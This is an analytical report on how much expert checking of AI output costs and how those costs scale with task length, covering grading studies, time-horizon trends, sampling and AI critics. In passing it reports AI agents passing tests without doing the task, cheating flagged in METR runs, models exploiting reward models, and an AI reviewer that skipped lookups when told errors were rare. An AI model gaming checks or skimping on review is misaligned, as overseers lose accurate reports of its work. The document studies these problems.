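In early trials by Starace and colleagues, human experts took "tens of hours" to grade a single paper. For a chart comparing people with AI judges, the researchers assumed 12 hours per paper at a hypothetical $100 an hour, or $1,200. Twelve hours looks low compared with the trials. It allows only 1.7 minutes per requirement for a paper with the average number of requirements. The researchers had stopped dividing the work into smaller requirements once an expert could review each one in under 15 minutes.

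Their AI judge, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, cost $66 for each attempt it graded. Measured against human graders' verdicts, it scored 0.83 on a scale of accuracy where 1 is perfect and random marking scored 0.49. The comparison counts the human verdicts as correct, so it can't detect the mistakes people make after hundreds of small verdicts in a row.

Writing each list of requirements was separate work that took many tens of hours and the help of one of the paper's original authors. A developer can reuse the list for every later attempt at the same paper, but someone checking a single piece of new work would use theirs only once.

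PaperBench doesn't provide a usable figure for checking time as a share of the time the task takes, because nobody finished the task. Starace and colleagues hired eight people who had or were pursuing PhDs in machine learning. On three papers, their best attempts met 41.4% of the weighted requirements after 48 hours of work. The twelve hours of checking are a quarter of 48, but those 48 hours produced less than half of a replication.

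### How often experts agree

If a second expert would often reverse the first one's verdict, a developer has to pay for several verdicts on each output. GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human professional's, they rated GPT-5's version better 23% of the time.

There is much more data on expert checking in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer to a medical question met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

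Physicians agreed on nearly 78% of cases, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because they judged the criterion met 77% of the time. Two people who each gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The physicians' agreement was a little over a third of the way from 65% to 100%.

Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians can't explain the disagreement. Cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had more than twice the odds of a split verdict. Cases where medicine has no settled answer were no more likely to split physicians than other cases. Writing clearer questions might therefore improve agreement more than replacing the graders, although unclear questions explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians who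 judged cases in their own specialty didn't disagree detectably less often, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

Agreement between experts also depends on which model's answers they are judging. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other more senior doctors, graded AI models' answers to 250 Chinese medical cases. For the three models with the best agreement, the groups agreed poorly on 5% to 7% of cases, compared with about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A developer therefore can't assume that an agreement rate measured on one model's answers will hold for another's.

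The questions and reference answers that experts write need checking too. Each task in the full GDPval set went through an average of five human reviews before anyone used it to test a model. Those reviews add to the cost of a gold label, but the $86 figure doesn't include them.

### Mathematicians refereeing AI-written proofs

Checking a proof takes experts a long time, even though everything they need is on the page. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 people with PhD-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science graded AI proofs of university-level problems, each in the field they publish in. They spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 21 hours each. Where possible, two experts graded each problem independently, and a third settled disagreements.

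Some teams have saved time by letting AI help the graders. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could read an AI-written summary of each proof before marking it correct or incorrect. The five experts in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) could see an AI's own judgment of the proof as they chose a grade. Wrong AI suggestions have swayed radiologists, and in these two projects the experts' grades become the gold labels. *The Open Proof Corpus* compared human grades with an AI judge's before and after introducing the summaries, and found no significant change in how often they matched. This offers some reassurance about summaries, but less about showing graders an AI's verdict, which is a stronger nudge.

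Proofs of new results are harder to referee because there is no published solution to compare them with. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes an ongoing test in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research before publishing the proofs. The organizers didn't grade the first batch. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), expert reviewers judged that about five of the ten solutions by an internal OpenAI model were correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six solutions by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent.

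For the second batch, the organizers tested four systems on ten problems and had two or three mathematicians referee each proof. If every system attempted every problem, this required 80 to 120 referee reports. The referees judged that six of the ten proofs from one system, described in *ProofCouncil* (2026), were correct, needing at most minor revisions.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used these reports to test AI graders on proofs with undisputed verdicts. The researchers excluded one error-ridden system, which left at most 30 proofs. They kept a proof only if every referee thought it needed major revisions or every referee thought it was essentially flawless. Sixteen proofs qualified, of which 13 were flawed and 3 were correct. The referees didn't necessarily disagree seriously about the others, since a proof that needed small repairs would also have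 been excluded.

Producing a proof can now cost much less than having people read it. ProofCouncil's model calls cost about $350 per problem in the second batch, and a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12. In the third batch, released in October 2026, a system that called OpenAI's Astra model once per problem cost $36 to run on all ten problems, or $3.60 per proof (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). If two referees each spent just one hour on a proof at the $100 hourly rate that Starace and colleagues assumed, refereeing would cost $200, more than 50 times as much. Wrong proofs also take up referees' time, and the third batch's evaluation includes the burden of reading them.

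Mathematicians can avoid much of this work by having a computer check the proof. Lean, the best-known program for this, verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems attempted 68 open problems with a budget of $300 each, and a formal check confirmed every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. In August 2026, OpenAI released Astra's results on ten more unsolved problems, each with a Lean certificate, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

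A proof checker rejects a faulty argument however polished it is, so people no longer have to search for gaps in the reasoning, which is the slowest part of refereeing. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve, and *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that experts have only begun to understand the ideas in the solutions. No equivalent checker exists for legal memos or treatment plans.

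### The records in one table

The table also includes some cheaper judgments for comparison with the expert figures. The cheapest in the earlier reading experiments was a 45-second answer to a QuALITY question, which cost about $0.33. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) paid three freelancers with fact-checking experience $2 for each AI-written biographical paragraph they checked. Each paragraph took three to five minutes, so they earned $24 to $40 an hour.

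Every row covers checking. The records with no figure for hours per judgment come last.

| Output judged | Raters | Hours per judgment | Cost per judgment | Agreement | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about a story | Experienced readers | 0.05 | $1.50 or $3, paid | No figure | Wen and colleagues, 2024 |
| Biographical paragraph | Freelance fact-checkers | 0.05 to 0.08 | $2, paid | 74% to 85% on single facts | *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, February 2024 |
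| Short program | Student programmers | 0.15 | $1 to $9, paid | Correlation of 0.63 | Wen and colleagues, 2024 |
| Answer on law, surgery or Lojban, with web research | Screened freelancers | About 0.33 | $17.50, paid | No figure | Recchia and colleagues, 2025 |
| Professional deliverables | Experts in the occupation | 1.8 | $86, from median wages | 71% | Patwardhan and colleagues, October 2025 |
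| Replication of a research paper | Machine-learning experts | 12, assumed; "tens of hours" in trials | $1,200, at an assumed rate | No figure | Starace and colleagues, April 2025 |
| One criterion for a medical answer | Physicians | No figure | No figure | Split on 22.5% of cases | Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026 |
| University-level proofs | PhD-level mathematicians and computer scientists | No figure; over 1,000 in total | No figure | No figure | *QEDBENCH*, February 2026 |
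| Research-level proof | Two or three mathematicians | No figure | No figure | Clear-cut for 16 of at most 30 | *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, May 2026 |

Several figures that are easy to mistake for the time or money spent on checking are for other work. GDPval's 404 minutes and $361 are for doing the task, as are PaperBench's 48 hours. ProofCouncil's $350 and the $300 budget in *FrontierMath Erdős* paid for AI models to look for proofs. The many tens of hours spent on each PaperBench grading list were preparation for checking and don't include grading any attempts.

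The dollar figures are least reliable for the most qualified raters. The four cheapest rows record what researchers actually paid, but none of those raters had to be subject specialists. The $86 is estimated from median wages and the $1,200 from a round number. A hospital consultant or senior lawyer could easily charge several times the $47 an hour implied by GDPval.

Even so, hourly pay explains little of the range of costs in the table. Grading a replication costs 600 times as much as checking a biographical paragraph, but the assumed hourly rate is only 2.5 to 4 times as high, while the work takes 140 to 240 times as long. If the replication takes 30 hours to grade instead of 12, grading it costs $3,000 at the same hourly rate.

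## How checking costs grow as tasks get longer and harder

Because time explains most of the difference in cost between a short check and a long one, a developer can estimate the bill from four numbers:

cost = N × L × s × w.

N is the number of judgments, L is the time an expert would need to do one task, s is the checking share and w is the rater's hourly pay. The time per check is L × s. The two budgets below are illustrative.

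| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Time to do the task | 40 minutes | 8 hours |
| Checking share | 25% | 25% |
| Time per check | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Hourly pay | $30 | $100 |
| Total cost | $50,000 | $2 million |

The second budget is 40 times the first, because each check takes 12 times as long and the raters earn 3.3 times as much. The 25% share is an assumption, close to the 27% that Patwardhan and colleagues recorded for GDPval's professional deliverables.

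L has to be an average over all tasks, and a few very long ones can dominate it. In GDPval's public set of 220 tasks, the median task takes 5 hours, the mean is 9.5 hours and the longest takes 100. The longest in the full set of 1,320 takes an estimated 605 hours. If checking takes 27% as long as the task, reviewing its output once would take about 163 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

If task length doubles every D months and the other terms stay fixed, a present cost of C grows to C × 2^(t/D) after t months. It reaches a budget of B when

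t = D × log₂(B / C).

A developer who spends $50,000 on checking now and can afford $2 million can cover a fortyfold increase, or 5.3 doublings of task length. By then, the 40-minute tasks have become 27-hour tasks, and few people qualified to check those would work for $30 an hour. If pay rises to $100 an hour, the budget runs out after 3.6 doublings, when tasks take eight hours.

Because of the logarithm, a one-time saving delays the point at which the budget runs out by only a fixed amount of time. Halving the cost of checking, by whatever means, delays it by one doubling period.

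### How fast task length is growing

D usually comes from METR, which contracts skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human task length at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a 50% chance of success.

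METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models can complete tasks about as long as a human work week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year and the fortyfold margin lasts 19 months. If checking costs grow in proportion to task length, a $2 million checking program would cost $20 million after one year and $200 million after two.

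The budget might grow too, but even if it doubled every year, the cost would grow much faster, and the fortyfold margin would run out after 27 months instead of 19.

An earlier fit gave slower growth. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, the margin would last about 23 months, or 18 to 28 months across the interval.

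METR's trend is more robust than its estimates for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. If a developer used METR's horizon to estimate present costs, an error of that size would shift the date its budget runs out by about four months in either direction. The reanalysis could not test for one bias, stronger people attempting the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

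The time horizon measures how long people take to do a task, but doesn't directly measure how long they take to check it. It also comes mainly from self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. It also says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the older set of tasks. The new set has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are estimates. The new set also includes a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough.

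Everyday work may involve much shorter tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam also found that, since June, OpenAI's internal figure had grown much more slowly than the projections. A developer that collects ratings on its employees' ordinary requests could therefore have years longer than METR's rate implies.

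The doublings also need not be evenly spaced. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although each step raises the cost of checking tenfold. A developer whose raters now check very short tasks could see costs jump early.

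### If the checking share changes

The formula for t assumes that checking time grows in proportion to task length, L. If it instead grows as L^b, each doubling of task length multiplies checking time by 2^b, and a fortyfold margin is used up after 5.3/b doublings.

| b | Checking time when task length doubles | Doublings | Months, at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays the same | No limit | No limit |
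| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | 10.6 | 38 |
| 1 | Doubles | 5.3 | 19 |
| 2 | Quadruples | 2.7 | 10 |

A value of 2 would apply if errors lay in the interactions between parts of the work, so that a rater had to compare every part with every other. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

No published study seems to have estimated b, even though b affects the result more than any plausible error in METR's doubling time would. OpenAI may already have suitable data, because its software recorded how long reviewers spent on GDPval tasks, which took from half an hour to 100 hours to complete.

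The checking share rises when the rater doesn't know the material, however long the task is. Someone who knows a codebase might make a change in two hours, while an outside rater spends three hours learning the code well enough to judge it. The checking share is then 150%, and the developer would save money by having the insider do the work.

Automatic tests lower the share only to the extent that passing them means the work is right. A few unit tests can miss rare faults, and AI agents sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. According to Metavert, on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes. This is a share of the runs scored as successes, so it isn't a false positive rate. A developer who relied on those tests alone would still have credited agents with a substantial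 amount of work they hadn't properly done.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has the clearest examples of AI work that takes little effort to check, such as the AI-written solutions to open problems that came with Lean certificates in 2026. Lean relies on a small program, called the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians who trust the kernel can skip the proof. They still have to check that the formal statement, including the definitions it uses, matches the original problem, and that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions. Lean can list those assumptions automatically, but it can't detect a badly chosen statement. For example, a theorem about all objects with properties A and B is trivially true if no object has both.

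Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proof would take an expert 200 hours to write and 50 hours to referee. If reading its formal statement takes two hours, checking falls from 25% of the writing time to 1%. A proof twice as long of an equally simple statement would still take two hours to check, or 0.5% of the writing time. This is the case where b is zero, and it is less realistic in new areas of mathematics, where the statement may depend on pages of unfamiliar definitions.

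A certificate also saves work for everyone who uses the result later. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author organizes an argument once, while each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Rating operations repeat work in the same way when three experts each have to work through every output. With a machine-checked proof, the three could share one careful reading of the statement.

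Experts may take much longer to understand the ideas in a proof than a machine takes to check it, but a developer who only wants to know whether to reward the model can skip that work.

### How much checking is worth paying for

A developer doesn't have to find every error at any price. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for a single defect. If there is one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

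1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time needed to find it. A missed defect costs c minutes of work later, and a defect caught in time costs R minutes to repair. For an AI whose drafts contain a defect with probability q, the total cost is lowest when the checker spends

V = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (c − R).

If q is below q₀, checking costs more than it saves.

In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The threshold q₀ is then 0.85%. The best checking time is about 20 minutes for an AI that errs half the time and 12 minutes for one that errs 10% of the time. Each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the best checking time by 11.5 minutes.

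Better AI makes this work faster but no more accurate. As the error rate falls, a checker who follows the rule spends less time checking, and so still lets through a defect in 0.85% of drafts as long as q stays above the threshold.

Checking costs fall as models improve only if the developer keeps rating the same tasks. A developer who always collects ratings at the limit of what a model can do gets no such saving, because any model, however capable, by definition fails half the time at its 50% time horizon.

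The effect of longer tasks depends on what else grows with them. If κ, R and c all grow twelvefold, the threshold stays at 0.85% and the best checking time also grows twelvefold, which matches the constant checking share in the cost formula. If only κ grows, so that finding a defect takes an hour but missing one still wastes ten hours, the threshold rises to about 10%. Checking an AI that is wrong in one draft out of twelve would then not be worth the time.

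These results assume that each extra minute of checking is as likely as the last to turn up a defect that is still hidden. Under two other search patterns that Lijo tried, checking time no longer fell with the logarithm of the error rate, but checkers who overestimate the AI's reliability were still predicted to work faster and let more errors through. With the example's numbers, someone who believes an AI is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted.

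Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo calculates that consultants with GPT-4 and some training in using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without GPT-4, but were right 60.0% of the time instead of 84.5%. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in errors gives 47 minutes per additional error. The AI saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, on a task that took about 38 minutes to begin with.

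The person who decides how much to check often doesn't pay for the errors that get through. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) sets out the costs of a worker who hands a whole task to an AI as

C_a + C_v + (1 − p)φC_w.

C_a is the cost of using the AI, C_v the cost of checking its output, and C_w the cost of doing the task by hand. The AI is right with probability p. When it is wrong, checking exposes the error with probability φ, and the worker then redoes the task. Undetected errors add nothing to the total cost. A worker who cared only about these costs would never check, because checking takes time and finding an error creates more work. Raters paid a flat fee per judgment have a similar incentive.

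Reviewing AI output takes time even when the output is perfect. Using GDPval's average times for doing and reviewing a task, Lijo shows that reviewing every deliverable limits the speedup to 3.7 times, however good or fast the model is. In general the limit is 1/s, where s is the review time as a fraction of the time a person takes to do the task. A developer or employer who wants a larger speedup has to check faster or leave some outputs unchecked.

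### Checking only a sample

A developer rarely needs 10,000 judgments to measure how often a model is wrong. A random sample of 400 gives a 95% margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points, whether the model has produced 10,000 outputs or ten million. At $200 per two-hour check, the sample costs $80,000, compared with $2 million for 10,000 checks. Rising costs would cancel this 25-fold saving once the cost per check had doubled 4.6 times, which would take about 17 months if it grew as fast as task length at METR's latest rate.

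Showing that failures are rare takes far larger samples. If k checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/k. Showing that it is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean checks, which cost $60,000 at $200 each, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, which cost $600,000. The checks have to cover the kind of task the model will face, and people have to do them well enough to notice errors.

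*SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of software bugs, used human reviewers to check only a sample. AI judges decided that 4,068 bugs met the benchmark's quality criteria, and four people then reviewed a random 50 of them. At least three of the four accepted 47, or 94%. With so small a sample, the true share of suitable bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%, so the benchmark might contain fewer than 100 unsuitable bugs or more than 600.

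After reading the AI judges' reasoning, the reviewers raised the number of bugs they accepted to 49. The reasoning may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may simply have persuaded them, so the 94% is the more independent figure. The sample included only bugs that the AI judges had accepted, so it can't show how many real bugs the judges rejected.

Sampling works less well for training than for measurement. Checking one output in 25 lets a developer estimate how often a model fails, but leaves the other 24 unrated. The developer can fit a reward model to the sample and use it to score the rest, but the language model may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Sampling also doesn't protect users from errors in unchecked outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade the severity of GPT-5's failures on GDPval, and about 3% were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis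 or advice to commit fraud. Checking one deliverable in 25 at random would, on average, miss 96% of these catastrophic failures.

Reviewers can learn more in the same number of hours by choosing what to check. A GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Once a developer knows which tasks are in each group, repeatedly checking the first two groups reveals little. METR focuses its own reviewers' time in a similar way. It runs each agent about 1,000 times, uses AI models, keyword searches and manual inspection to flag possible cheating, and has several people check the flagged runs. Nobody rechecks the other runs, so this process misses any cheating that wasn't flagged.

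### AI critics

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained AI critics to list possible errors in another model's output for a person to check. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' reviews to human-written ones 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

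False alarms take up some of the time that a critic saves. Suppose a full check takes two hours, and a critic lists four possible errors that take ten minutes each to investigate. A rater who checks only those spends 40 minutes, even if three are false alarms. This cuts checking time by two thirds, which offsets 1.6 doublings of that time, or just under six months of growth. But the rater won't find any errors that the critic missed.

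In the 2026 software study that used Claude Opus 5, the best AI reviewer failed to report 36% of the bugs that people had discovered only after accepting a change. Suppose a human reviewer misses 40% of the same bugs. About 14% would get past both reviewers if their mistakes were unrelated, but as many as 36% would if they tended to miss the same bugs.

Some evidence suggests that people and AI judges find the same cases difficult. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared an AI judge's verdicts on proposed bug fixes with a consensus of human raters. The judge disagreed with the consensus on 25 fixes, and in 22 of these it had approved a fix that people rejected. The human raters had disagreed with each other on 14 of those 22 before discussing them. Sending every disputed fix to a discussion would have caught those 14 but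 missed the other eight, on which the raters had agreed from the start.

In 15 of the 34 cases where human raters in that study disagreed, a rater had overlooked or misapplied a requirement in the written criteria. Only two of the disagreements were about whether the code worked. An AI critic that checked the requirements one by one might help raters avoid missing or misapplying them, even if it were no better than people at finding bugs.

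Agreement rates can also make AI graders seem closer to replacing experts than they are. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This average is weak evidence about whether polished but wrong work would mislead the grader, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

An AI critic may check less thoroughly when it is told that errors are rare. In an experiment by Lijo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. It could look up lines in the filings one at a time, and its instructions set a price for each lookup and each missed error. Thirty percent of the drafts had one wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this, it missed none of the wrong figures. When it was told that only 3% of drafts had an error, it made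 no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure.

Adding an instruction to treat the claimed error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the claim unverified but looked up nothing. The model could find the errors, since it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. These results come from one model in a test with planted errors and explicit prices, so they don't show how often AI reviewers skimp on checking in ordinary use. They suggest that developers should record what an AI reviewer checked as well as what it concluded.

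Developers can afford a lot of AI review. All 540 sessions in the main experiment would have cost $9.27 at list prices, or less than two cents each. At that price, nearly the whole cost of a check by a person and an AI critic is the person's time, so the saving depends almost entirely on how much of the output the person still reads.

### Checking that costs too much and checking that nobody can do

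Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe an economy in which the cost of automating work falls exponentially while the cost of verifying it remains tied to human time. They suggest that chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code were the first widely adopted AI products partly because people can check their outputs in seconds. In their model, firms have a growing incentive to use AI's work unchecked as it takes on longer tasks. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure either cost. Its assumption that verification remains tied to human time also fits mathematics less well now that a computer can check a proof.

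Catalini and colleagues distinguish work that is too expensive to verify from work that is infeasible to verify. The cost formula covers only the first kind. Checking is too expensive when qualified people could find the errors but would charge more than the developer can pay, or more than the errors would cost. A bigger budget, a smaller sample or a better tool can solve that problem. Checking is infeasible, at least for now, when no available expert would recognize the errors even with unlimited time.

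A small change to the search model shows the difference. Suppose raters could ever recognize only a share a of the defects. The chance of finding a defect within V minutes becomes

a × (1 − e^(−V/κ)).

More time raises the chance that raters catch an error, but only up to the share of errors they are able to recognize. If 20% of outputs are wrong and raters can recognize 60% of the errors, they will approve at least 8 wrong outputs in every 100 they check, however much the developer spends. If the model makes fewer errors but the remaining ones are more obscure, raters may be able to recognize a smaller share of them.

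A shortage of experts can make checking impossible in practice, even when experts could do it in principle and the developer could afford to pay them. The 10,000 two-hour checks in the illustrative budget take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. If tasks became 40 times as long, the same program would need 400 people. Developers could probably hire 400 accountants, but some research fields don't have 400 specialists in the world.

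Catalini and colleagues predict that the supply of experts will shrink, because AI is taking over the junior work through which people used to become experts. They do not test this prediction. They also warn against filling the gap with AI reviewers that share the blind spots of the models they check. If neither people nor AI reviewers recognize a kind of error, adding more AI reviewers won't help catch it.

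Developers can test whether more checking time would help by planting known errors in long outputs and giving experts increasing amounts of time to find them. If the share of errors found keeps rising, paying for more hours would help. If it levels off well below 100%, the experts are probably missing knowledge or evidence that they can't get from extra hours. Some of the checks have to be very long, because the reading experiments suggest that additional time may do little until a rater reaches the decisive passage.

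Someone has to understand an error to plant it, so planted errors can't include mistakes that no expert would recognize. Those mistakes would come to light only through later evidence, such as a failed experiment, a patient who gets worse or a bridge that cracks.
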